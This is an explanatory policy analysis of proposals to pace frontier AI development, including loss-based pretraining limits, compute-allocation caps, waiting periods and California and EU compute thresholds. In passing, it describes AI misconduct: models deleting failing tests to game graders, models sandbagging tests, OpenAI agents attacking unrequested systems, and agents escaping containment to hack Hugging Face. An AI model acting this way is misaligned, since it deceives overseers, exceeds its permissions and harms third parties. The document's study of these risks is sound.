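Pachocki proposed such a limit on 22 November 2026, in the post that disclosed OpenAI's losses. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the limit is a loss of 0.75 and the milestone is a monitoring system that catches 99% of planted acts of sabotage. A laboratory whose best base model has a loss of 0.76 could keep training that model with RL, but could not train a base model with a loss of 0.74 until its monitoring system reached the milestone. One practical advantage of using loss is that a laboratory can track it during a pretraining run and stop before it crosses the limit, whereas a capability index requires a finished model.

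The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in December, "We must establish a stopping point." OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported limits in an essay of their own, and wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Neither essay names an outside body to check whether a laboratory kept to the limit.

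### Why Pachocki would limit the base model

Pachocki focuses on pretraining because, he says, the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that pretraining has produced. He describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can be used to store it in less space. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so more predictable tokens take fewer bits. Dividing the loss by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the average number of bits per token.

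The table converts the losses that Pachocki connects with particular models or abilities, as overfeed.news lists them.

| Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 0.98–1.01 | Further transformative capabilities (a forecast) |

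The first three rows pair a measured loss with something a model has already done. They do not show that the lower loss was the cause, because the model that produced the mathematical results also received far more RL than GPT-4. The last row is conjecture. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can do so now.

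OpenAI also found that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. This fits Pachocki's view that prediction is a separate ability that reasoning draws on.

Even if Pachocki is right that RL only harnesses what pretraining produced, there may be a great deal left to harness. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, the RL-trained model solved far fewer new problems on its first attempt than its base model did in hundreds of attempts. Pachocki's claim supports limiting pretraining as a way to stop adding to what RL can harness, but it does not imply that progress would stop soon afterwards.

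### Which further training the limit would cover

The limit could stop the imaginary laboratory from training its old model on a trillion tokens of new code, but not from running RL on coding tasks.

OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so its proposed limit might miss continued pretraining on cardiology journals, which could make a model much better at medicine while barely changing its loss on code. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, measured open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that a model with a low loss on one usually had a low loss on the others. But those models had broad pretraining, and the pattern might not hold for a model given further training only on medicine. A limit meant to cover such training would need a test text that includes medicine.

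Larsen and colleagues' analysis for the AI Futures Project lists four problems with the measure that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between laboratories. A loss does not correspond to an evaluation that anyone can act on, such as a test of whether a model can help build a weapon. The measure does not account for advances outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, though it must be above zero because some text is unpredictable for any reader (a programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum").

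Losses are hard to compare between models partly because laboratories use different tokenizers. Suppose one laboratory's tokenizer splits a file into 400 tokens and another's splits it into 300. If the first model has a loss of 0.75 per token and the second a loss of 1.00, both have a total loss of 300. They predict the file equally well, although the second model's reported loss is a third higher. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for this.

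A larger problem is that each lab tests on its own private code, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves, as Faisal notes. Kaplan says labs could apply the proposal individually. In that case OpenAI's limit might be 0.75 and Anthropic's 0.24, and it would take some other measure to show that the two were equally strict. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily make a shared test set. It would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

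### How fast the loss is falling

How much a limit would set a developer back depends on how quickly its base models would otherwise have improved. In METR's analysis, Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses OpenAI had published, leaving out its newest internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

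| | At the rate before February 2026 | At the rate since |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss that a six-month limit would prevent | 0.011 | 0.078 |
| Time to improve as much as from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 15 months | 2 months |
| Time to fall from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 | 2.7–3.6 years | 5–6 months |

A pretraining limit in 2024 would have done little to slow OpenAI, because its main advances over the following year came from RL on a base model of about the same quality. Six months under a limit now would prevent as much improvement in loss as OpenAI made in three and a half years at the old rate. RL could continue in both cases, but now OpenAI would have to do it without a much better base model.

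The new rate is less certain than the measured loss figures. The steeper line covers less than a year, and METR estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). After Anthropic published its own curve, METR added that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

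That difference supports a mundane explanation of OpenAI's break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Brockman had described Spud, the company's model of about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If this account is right, the fast decline is partly a one-off, and a limit would prevent less than the table suggests. However, Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, in which case a limit would prevent more. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the decline came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

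It is also unclear how much capability a lower loss brings. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index accelerated in early 2026. In a research note in December, METR staff suggested that benchmark scores depend on both the quality of the base model and how well the finished model uses extra tokens when it answers. If OpenAI's earlier models improved mainly in their use of tokens, and its 2026 models mainly in their base, the indexes would rise steadily throughout. METR presents this as a possible explanation and says that its notes get less review than its reports. On current evidence, a sevenfold increase in the rate at which loss falls does not mean that models become more useful or more dangerous seven times as fast.

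### How much progress would continue under the limit

The most direct estimate comes from open models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's base model, adjusted for differences in tokenizers, and fitted this equation:

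capability score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c, the yearly rise in scores among models with equally good bases, was 6.9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (6.9/13.3, or 52%) did not depend on a lower loss. Ivanov concludes that if the result holds for frontier laboratories, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

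He is unsure that it would hold there, and it could be wrong in either direction. Open developers often train on answers from stronger closed models. A limit on every laboratory would slow the supply of those models, so less than half of the progress might continue. But laboratories under a limit would also move researchers and chips from pretraining to RL, so more than half might continue. Ivanov allows for this second possibility by writing "at most halve".

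A limit on pretraining loss set at OpenAI's 2024 level would probably have done little to slow the company in 2025. GPT-5.2 scored 10.6 points higher on Epoch AI's index than o1, which was released a year earlier, with little change in pretraining loss. That is about three-quarters of the usual yearly gain among the best reasoning models. Because the comparison starts from o1, it excludes the one-time gain from the move to reasoning models. However, it covers only two models from one company, and GPT-5.2 may have used a new base model despite the similar loss.

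### Gaming the measure

Kaplan agrees that laboratories should track loss, but objects to basing a limit on it. His objection that loss does not capture RL rests on measured scores for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. His other two objections concern how laboratories would respond to a limit.

One objection is that a developer could raise a model's measured loss without making the model weaker. As 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) summarises the argument, the developer could change how it trains the model or formats the test, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to every Z in the test text. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its measured loss would be infinite.

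A subtler version would be easy to build. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and gives the remaining 10% to a token that never occurs in the test:

new loss = old loss − ln 0.9 ≈ old loss + 0.105

A model with a true loss of 0.70 would now have a measured loss of 0.805. The developer could restore the original probabilities exactly by blocking the unused token when customers ran the model. The trick would hide about eight months of progress at the 2026 rate.

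An auditor who examined the probabilities would catch this quickly. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model a short extra round of training to reveal anything the developer had hidden. It would be harder to judge a developer that trained its model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, which might raise its loss on ordinary next-token prediction for legitimate reasons. A developer might also include data that raised the loss in a way a short round of training could not reverse. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would notice flagrant cheating and the rule could then be improved. No one has tested this, because no laboratory has yet had a reason to report a high loss.

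### Whether a limit would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan also argues that if a rule restricts only pretraining, companies will put more effort into RL, which he writes "may be a more dangerous path." He reports evidence that faulty RL environments contributed to some recent incidents in which models behaved in ways their developers did not intend.

A faulty environment could do this if, for example, the model has to repair a program and can edit the tests used to grade it. Suppose that in one of its sixteen attempts, the model deletes the failing test instead of fixing the bug. The grader gives that attempt full marks, so the update makes such behaviour more likely, and the model may later do the same in a customer's code. The more environments a laboratory builds, the more opportunities there are for such mistakes, especially if it builds them in a hurry.

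The incidents are evidence that RL can teach bad behaviour. The claim that a limit on pretraining would increase the danger overall is conjecture. Kaplan himself describes his evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Without a limit, laboratories would still run a great deal of RL, but on better base models, so a model that had learned to deceive its graders would be more capable. The shift towards RL under a limit might also be modest, since a laboratory that already splits its training compute equally between pretraining and RL could at most double its RL.

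Kaplan's argument supports adding rules for RL more strongly than it supports leaving pretraining unrestricted. Laboratories could agree to have outsiders inspect their RL environments, or to fix known faults before starting a large run. They would have a reason to do so whether or not pretraining loss is limited.

### The measures Kaplan proposes instead

Kaplan aims to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Besides loss, he would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

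A limit on overall capability would deal with RL directly. Unlike a limit on loss, it would have been stricter on o3 than on GPT-4.5. If the imaginary laboratory's model gained 10 points from six months of RL, those points would count as much as 10 points from a new base model. Training that improved only the model's chemistry would hardly change the score, so most narrow scientific work could continue. The other two measures are closer to the danger itself, because a model that performs only moderately on general benchmarks might still be good at hiding its actions from a monitor or speeding up its developer's research.

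Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives some figures of this kind, covering how much of its AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. This would provide the kind of outside checking that OpenAI's essays were criticised for not mentioning.

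These measures also have weaknesses. A laboratory can test a finished model only once its weights exist and could be stolen or misused. A model that recognised a test and deliberately did badly would appear safer than it was. The speed of AI research is hard to define, because faster coding does not necessarily mean faster discoveries. Loss is a cruder measure but is available earlier, and Kaplan notes that it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A rule could use loss to decide whether a pretraining run may continue, then use capability tests to decide whether RL on the resulting model may continue. This would fit Pachocki's proposal to base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements".

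Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of model development done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

### Whether existing base models are already good enough

Larsen and colleagues consider a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which companies do not train models with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They support it, but think other ways of slowing AI would work better.

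Their most serious concern is that existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system better than the best humans at AI research. They find it plausible that post-training could do this fairly efficiently. The limit would then probably fail when it was most needed, because such a system could build still more capable AI without crossing it, for example by inventing better RL methods or better ways to use inference compute.

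This is conjecture, and Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far further post-training depends on better base models. Some evidence supports the conjecture. With very little compute, RL taught the Kimi model to finish and check long programming tasks, and much of AI research is programming. But each increase in RL compute has so far brought limited gains, and in small experiments, models with a lower pretraining loss gained more from RL. Choosing a research direction is also much harder to grade than fixing a bug. No published experiment has tested whether a fixed frontier base can reach that level. A negotiator would therefore have to treat this as a risk of unknown size, which is a good argument for limiting post-training as well.

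Larsen and colleagues think the gap makes the proposal incomplete but not worthless. A limit on loss would still slow one source of progress and give companies a working standard to which they could add rules on post-training. But companies might adopt the limit and then cite it as a reason to resist anything stricter. Larsen and colleagues think the benefit of having a real standard most likely outweighs this risk, provided a reasonable third party decides whether companies have complied.

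### Overhang

The limit would also create an overhang. Laboratories could keep looking for better pretraining methods with small experiments, even though they could not use those methods in a model that crossed the limit. If the limit ended or a company broke it, the next training run could use all the accumulated methods. The methods could also leak, or another developer could steal them.

If gw's account is correct, OpenAI's pretraining made little progress for about two years while the company continued its research and accumulated chips, and then its pretraining loss fell several times faster than before. Nobody had forbidden OpenAI to pretrain, so the case is only an analogy, but it suggests that a developer can catch up quickly after a delay in using better methods.

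Allowing post-training reduces the overhang because some of the progress happens during the limit instead of waiting for the end. Ivanov's rates can illustrate this. Suppose that without any limit, models would improve by 13 points in a year:

| Rule for one year | Gain during the year | Gap to unrestricted progress at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 13 points | 0 |
| Limit on loss, RL allowed | 7 points | 6 points |
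| Limit on all capability gains | 0 | 13 points |

If the developer could use everything it had learned as soon as the limit ended, the jump would be at most 6 points under the limit on loss and 13 under the stricter one. In practice the jump would take time, since the largest pretraining runs last three or four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. It might also be larger than 6 points, because RL methods developed during the year could work better on a new base model.

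The overhang is smaller because 7 points are gained during the limit instead of after it, so the limit fails to delay them. This is an acceptable exchange for someone whose main worry is a sudden jump, but a poor one for someone who needs the full year to improve monitoring or who believes that 7 more points could produce a superhuman AI researcher.

Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, or unused means of progress. Companies that moved chips from improving models to other work could move them back, and companies that delayed releasing finished models would already have the capabilities. An overhang does more harm than good only if the later acceleration outweighs the time gained beforehand, and a limit that companies lifted gradually might never produce a sudden jump. Time gained early could be very valuable if laboratories used it to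 make their models easier to monitor.

Larsen and colleagues would limit research on pretraining methods as well as the largest runs, to reduce the overhang while keeping the delay. They say they would favour Pachocki's proposal much more if it included this restriction. The restriction would be hard to enforce, because a new method may need only a small experiment, which measuring the loss of finished base models would not detect. It would also require a definition of which research counts. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) addresses this problem by classifying what laboratories do with their compute.

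## Limiting compute by type of activity

Another approach limits how much of its computing a company may use to make AI more capable. Pretraining, RL and the experiments behind both would count toward the same limit. A company that gave up pretraining could use the freed chips for RL only within that limit, and it would gain nothing by relabeling one stage as another. The difficulty is deciding which activities count toward the limit.

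### What counts as a capabilities activity

Westover and Sheffield offer a definition of "capabilities activities" for use in legislation or voluntary commitments. They want a large cut in the compute spent on these activities to slow AI progress a lot, even if companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the definition. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even when they disagree about how much it improves AI.

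The simplest definition that meets these aims would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use their remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", though they suggest dropping one or both if the definition proves too hard to apply.

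When in doubt, they would rather count an activity that does not speed up AI than leave out one that does. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, because misclassifying one barely changes the total.

None of the three aims refers to a stage of training. Applying them consistently means treating RL and fine-tuning like pretraining, so the compute counts if it makes a model more capable, unless the work is narrow. Exempting all post-training would defeat the first aim, because OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 largely through post-training.

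The word "narrow" then has to distinguish product development from general improvement. Building an interface or connecting a model to a shop's stock database is clearly product development, since the weights stay the same. Training a model to fill in one insurer's claim forms probably is too. The preference for counting doubtful cases suggests that a company should get the exemption only if it can show that the gains stay within the product. This condition is an inference from the principle, and it would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to test the model on subjects outside its new training.

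### A budget for capabilities work

The definition is meant for proposals such as the one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Each company would log all its computing jobs, sort them into capabilities and other work, and publish the share of compute each received, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. The company would then move compute away from capabilities work, voluntarily or to comply with a legal cap.

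Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities, even if the same work also improves safety. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes. They class RL rollouts as internal use of a model, so both the rollouts and the weight updates would count, and a laboratory could not avoid the count by generating the rollouts first and training on them later. MIRI's draft leaves open whether both would count.

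Larsen and Dean (2026), in the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, illustrate the shift with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | About 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
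| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work falls from 66% to 20% of total compute, a 3.3-fold cut. If the company cut all of this work in proportion, an RL run that used to take three months would take ten. It could instead give up pretraining to preserve compute for RL.

The cap applies to the combined total, so splitting a large run into smaller ones would not help the company, though it might under MIRI's draft. But nothing limits how much training one set of weights can receive over the years. Because the cap is a share of the company's compute, it also rises as that compute grows. If the company's compute increased fourfold a year, 20% of it would equal the original 66% after about ten months, although the company would still be training less than it could have without the cap.

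Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up the building of better AI. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough on its own, and would use the year to set up a more durable regime, such as MIRI's agreement.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Requiring them to use all of it to serve outside customers would stop post-training as well as pretraining.

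### A hospital, a coding product and fifty sciences

Three cases show how the definition might work in practice. The hospital verdict follows closely from Westover and Sheffield's rule about small computations. The other two verdicts are inferred from their principles, although Dean and Larsen's broader definition covers the coding case more directly.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a frontier model with 37 billion active parameters on 400,000 patient records of 2,000 tokens each. By the usual counting rule, this takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 50 hours on one H100 chip at the speed MIRI assumes. A laboratory with 100,000 of these chips could do the same amount of computation in about two seconds. Whether the run counts therefore makes no practical difference, and the hospital could go ahead.

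The answer would change if the laboratory trained its general model on the hospital's records or on answers the hospital's doctors had corrected. Dean and Larsen count customer use as capabilities work if it feeds back into training. The AI Futures Project's August proposal goes further and would have companies agree not to train on customer data at all.

Suppose a laboratory uses 20% of its compute on RL for a coding product. It could call this product development, since customers pay for the result. But the same skill helps the laboratory write the software it uses to build AI, and training on code sometimes improves other skills too. Because the gains extend beyond the product, the run should count toward the limit under Westover and Sheffield's principles. An exemption would also give every laboratory a reason to describe its RL as product work. Dean and Larsen's list already includes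 training more capable models and the associated rollouts. The run alone would use up the whole allowance for capabilities work in their example.

Small coding runs are harder to deal with. Westover and Sheffield's rule would treat a run like the Kimi team's, which took under 300 chip-hours at MIRI's assumed speed, as negligible. That is accurate as a measure of compute, but a poor guide to how much the model improved. A cap would still slow such work somewhat, because developers usually need many experiments to learn which tasks are worth training on.

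In the last case, a laboratory trains one model on fifty scientific domains. Each domain might look like narrow product development on its own, but if auditors judged each run separately, a laboratory could divide any programme of general training into narrow pieces, and the definition would fail its second aim. Auditors should therefore judge all the training that goes into one set of weights together. Nobody has shown that training on fifty domains would improve a model outside them, but Westover and Sheffield prefer to count too much rather than too little, so this training should count. The case for an exemption would be stronger if the laboratory trained fifty separate copies and never combined them.

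Counting scientific training toward a compute cap would not prohibit it. The final stage of ether0's training took about 37,000 chip-hours. Fifty runs of that size would take 1.8 million chip-hours, about 5.5% of what 100,000 chips provide in two weeks. The laboratory could fit this within a 15% cap by giving up other work. That would suit someone who wants scientific training to continue more slowly, but not someone who wants the capabilities of existing models to stay where they are.

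### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the general idea its best-known statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

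His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They would examine training processes as well as finished models, so they could inspect the problems and graders the company uses for RL. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would try to coordinate with China.

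Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines possible legislation and again rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The proposal that most affects post-training is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. Because the rule depends on capabilities, it would apply to a model improved through RL alone as well as to one with a new base.

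The RL itself could continue. Amodei rejects a pause, so he probably doesn't intend the waiting period to forbid RL. But a literal reading might forbid it, since in RL each updated version of a model produces the attempts that train the next. A law would have to say that the rule applies only to finished models. It would also have to say whether an old model with six more months of RL is a "new frontier model", because Amodei would require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train or internally deploy one.

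Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period and has delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that the pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. A 14-day waiting period for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day period by about two months.

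These estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a model built by a group that prefers compute caps. The low figure for the pretraining delay still makes sense, since a company that goes six weeks without one large run can continue its experiments and RL. Lifland prefers capping the compute used for AI research to relying on Amodei's approach of blocking models that pass a capability threshold without better safeguards.

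The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that if automated AI research crossed a threshold of serious risk, policy should encourage companies to move resources towards safety work, running existing models, and developing new applications. Further training for a coding product might then count as developing an application and receive extra compute, whereas Dean and Larsen would count it against the cap.

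### Auditing purpose

An auditor can see how many chips a job used and read its code and data, but it is harder to establish why the company ran it. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects mix the two. Its August proposal would instead require companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute allocation. A company that used this allocation for capabilities research would pay the full cost of the work and share the results with its competitors.

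Companies that had to publish their safety experiments would avoid using their best methods in them, so they might learn less about their real models. A publication requirement would also work badly for medical training, since a laboratory could not publish patients' records. The proposal would allow auditors to approve exceptions and would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies misused all of it.

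Dean and Larsen define the activity by its effects rather than its intent, which creates a problem when one run serves two purposes. Suppose a laboratory uses RL to stop a coding model from deleting tests it cannot pass. The model becomes more honest and also more useful to programmers. Under their definition the whole run counts, so the laboratory would have to draw on the same compute allowance for safety repairs and ordinary product work. Counting only part of the run would be fairer, but laboratories would argue over what share to count. A laboratory could also do its safety training separately to keep it out of the count, but some of the benefit might be lost when it later trained the model on other tasks.

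Dean and Larsen list misclassified work among the problems that worry them most, and note that it can happen without deliberate deception. They suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a company had disguised a tenth of that compute, the chance of at least one such project appearing would be:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

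If it had disguised only 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. Readers would also have to recognise what the project was. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could hold the error in the disclosures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

A company could also outsource the work to another firm, which might generate rollouts as an ordinary paying customer, grade them, and sell the results back as training data. The August proposal would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and auditors and whistleblowers would have to help enforce that agreement.

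### Moving compute back

A company can reverse a reallocation without building or inventing anything. In Larsen and Dean's example, returning to the old allocation would immediately make 3.3 times as much compute available for capabilities work as the cap allows. In the two weeks between disclosures, the company could use as much compute for that work as the cap would allow in nearly seven weeks. Auditors with continuous access could notice sooner, and so could customers, because most of the chips would have to come from the service they were paying for.

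Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that progress could spike when the compute moves back to research and training runs. The spike might still be smaller than after a delay to training runs alone. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that slowing research as well as training runs limits the build-up of unused methods, so fewer would be available to apply at that point.

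## How existing laws and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act count later training

No law in force caps how much compute a company may use to make its AI more capable. But California and the European Union have rules for when further training changes a model's legal status, and the drafters of a halt could borrow them. California adds up the compute from all of a model's training. The European Union does the same when a company keeps training its own model, but when another company modifies the model, it compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used for the original training.

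### California's running total

California's 2025 bill SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models*, created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes the compute used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, RL or other material changes the developer makes later.

If a laboratory pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses 2 × 10²⁵ for RL, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The model becomes a frontier model partway through RL, although neither stage would cross the threshold alone. Calling part of the work mid-training would not change the total.

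A developer above the threshold has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, so further training can require a second report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. The law counts the compute a developer has used itself, so a start-up does not become a frontier developer just by fine-tuning another company's frontier model.

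California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning itself exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. At MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, $10 million would buy about 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the cap in MIRI's draft agreement.

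New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and New York's also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2026 California added two laws on outside auditors, but the threshold in SB 53 was still in force in December. In November the state published recommendations for stricter rules, which are not yet law. They include independent safety testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such testing would cover RL and fine-tuning while they were under way.

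### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act also uses a running total. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a developer's later work on its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, so the compute used for that work counts toward the total.

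Under a separate rule in the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties, such as documenting its changes and the new training data, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion, which leaves regulators some discretion. Because laboratories often keep their compute secret, the guidelines also set a fallback threshold for models with systemic risk. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

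For example, one company might train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3. Another company might then train it with a further 9 × 10²³ FLOP, about seven times as much as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's RL.

| Rule | Compute counted | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ (all training) | 10²⁶ | 4% of the threshold |
| AI Act, systemic risk | 3.9 × 10²⁴ (all training) | 10²⁵ | 39% of the threshold |
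| European guidelines, modifying another company's model | 9 × 10²³ (modification only) | 10²⁴ | 90% of the threshold |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 9 × 10²³ (modification only) | 10²³ | Nine times the cap |

The first two rows show the model's combined total, whichever company did the training. The modification changes nothing under the European rules but would seriously violate MIRI's draft.

Some modifications exceed the one-third threshold. Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2.5 reportedly used nearly six times the compute that had gone into the model before, or about 17 times the threshold. But reasoning training, the step that matters most for a halt, would have stayed well below the threshold in the case of o1. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain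 GPT-4o, so another company that turned GPT-4o into o1 would not have become a provider under the European criterion.

### Adding up training or judging each change

California's rule is meant to identify models that need public reporting, and the European rule determines when a second company should share responsibility for a model. Both work less well as limits on further training.

A company could stay below the European threshold by splitting its work into smaller modifications, as it could with MIRI's cap on each run. Ten modifications that each used 30% of the original training compute would each fall below the one-third threshold but together use three times the original compute.

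A limit set as a fraction of the original training compute also allows the most further training on the largest models. If a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a third of that is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than GPT-4's entire pretraining and 330 times MIRI's cap. This is reasonable for assigning responsibility, because when someone makes a small change to a huge model, the original developer has still done most of the work. But in a halt, it would allow the most further training on the models that negotiators were most worried about.

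Counting all of a model's training toward one total prevents a developer from evading a limit by splitting up a run, but it treats existing models unevenly. If a halt banned training beyond a total of 10²⁶ FLOP, a model already above that level could receive no further updates, even to fix a dangerous fault. A model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could receive another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL, which is 500 times MIRI's cap. A laboratory would then continue training its more efficient models.

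Total training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to capability. Epoch AI warns that if reasoning training keeps producing more capability per FLOP than pretraining, a model could stay far below a compute threshold yet exceed the abilities it was meant to detect. GPT-5 is a smaller-scale example. By Epoch's estimates, it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but scores about 12 points higher on the capability index. RL's advantage per FLOP may shrink as developers scale it up. A law could count a FLOP of RL more heavily than a FLOP of pretraining, but regulators would have to keep revising the weight.

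### Claude models below the threshold

McCandlish posted on X on 4 December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which shows that capability no longer closely tracks training compute. In a follow-up linked in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL. So these models were below California's threshold even when all of their training was counted together.

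Some models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov bases these guesses on prices and hardware because Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

The statement is still a problem for any rule with a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, and that this threshold alone could miss some highly capable models. He also said that relying on the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

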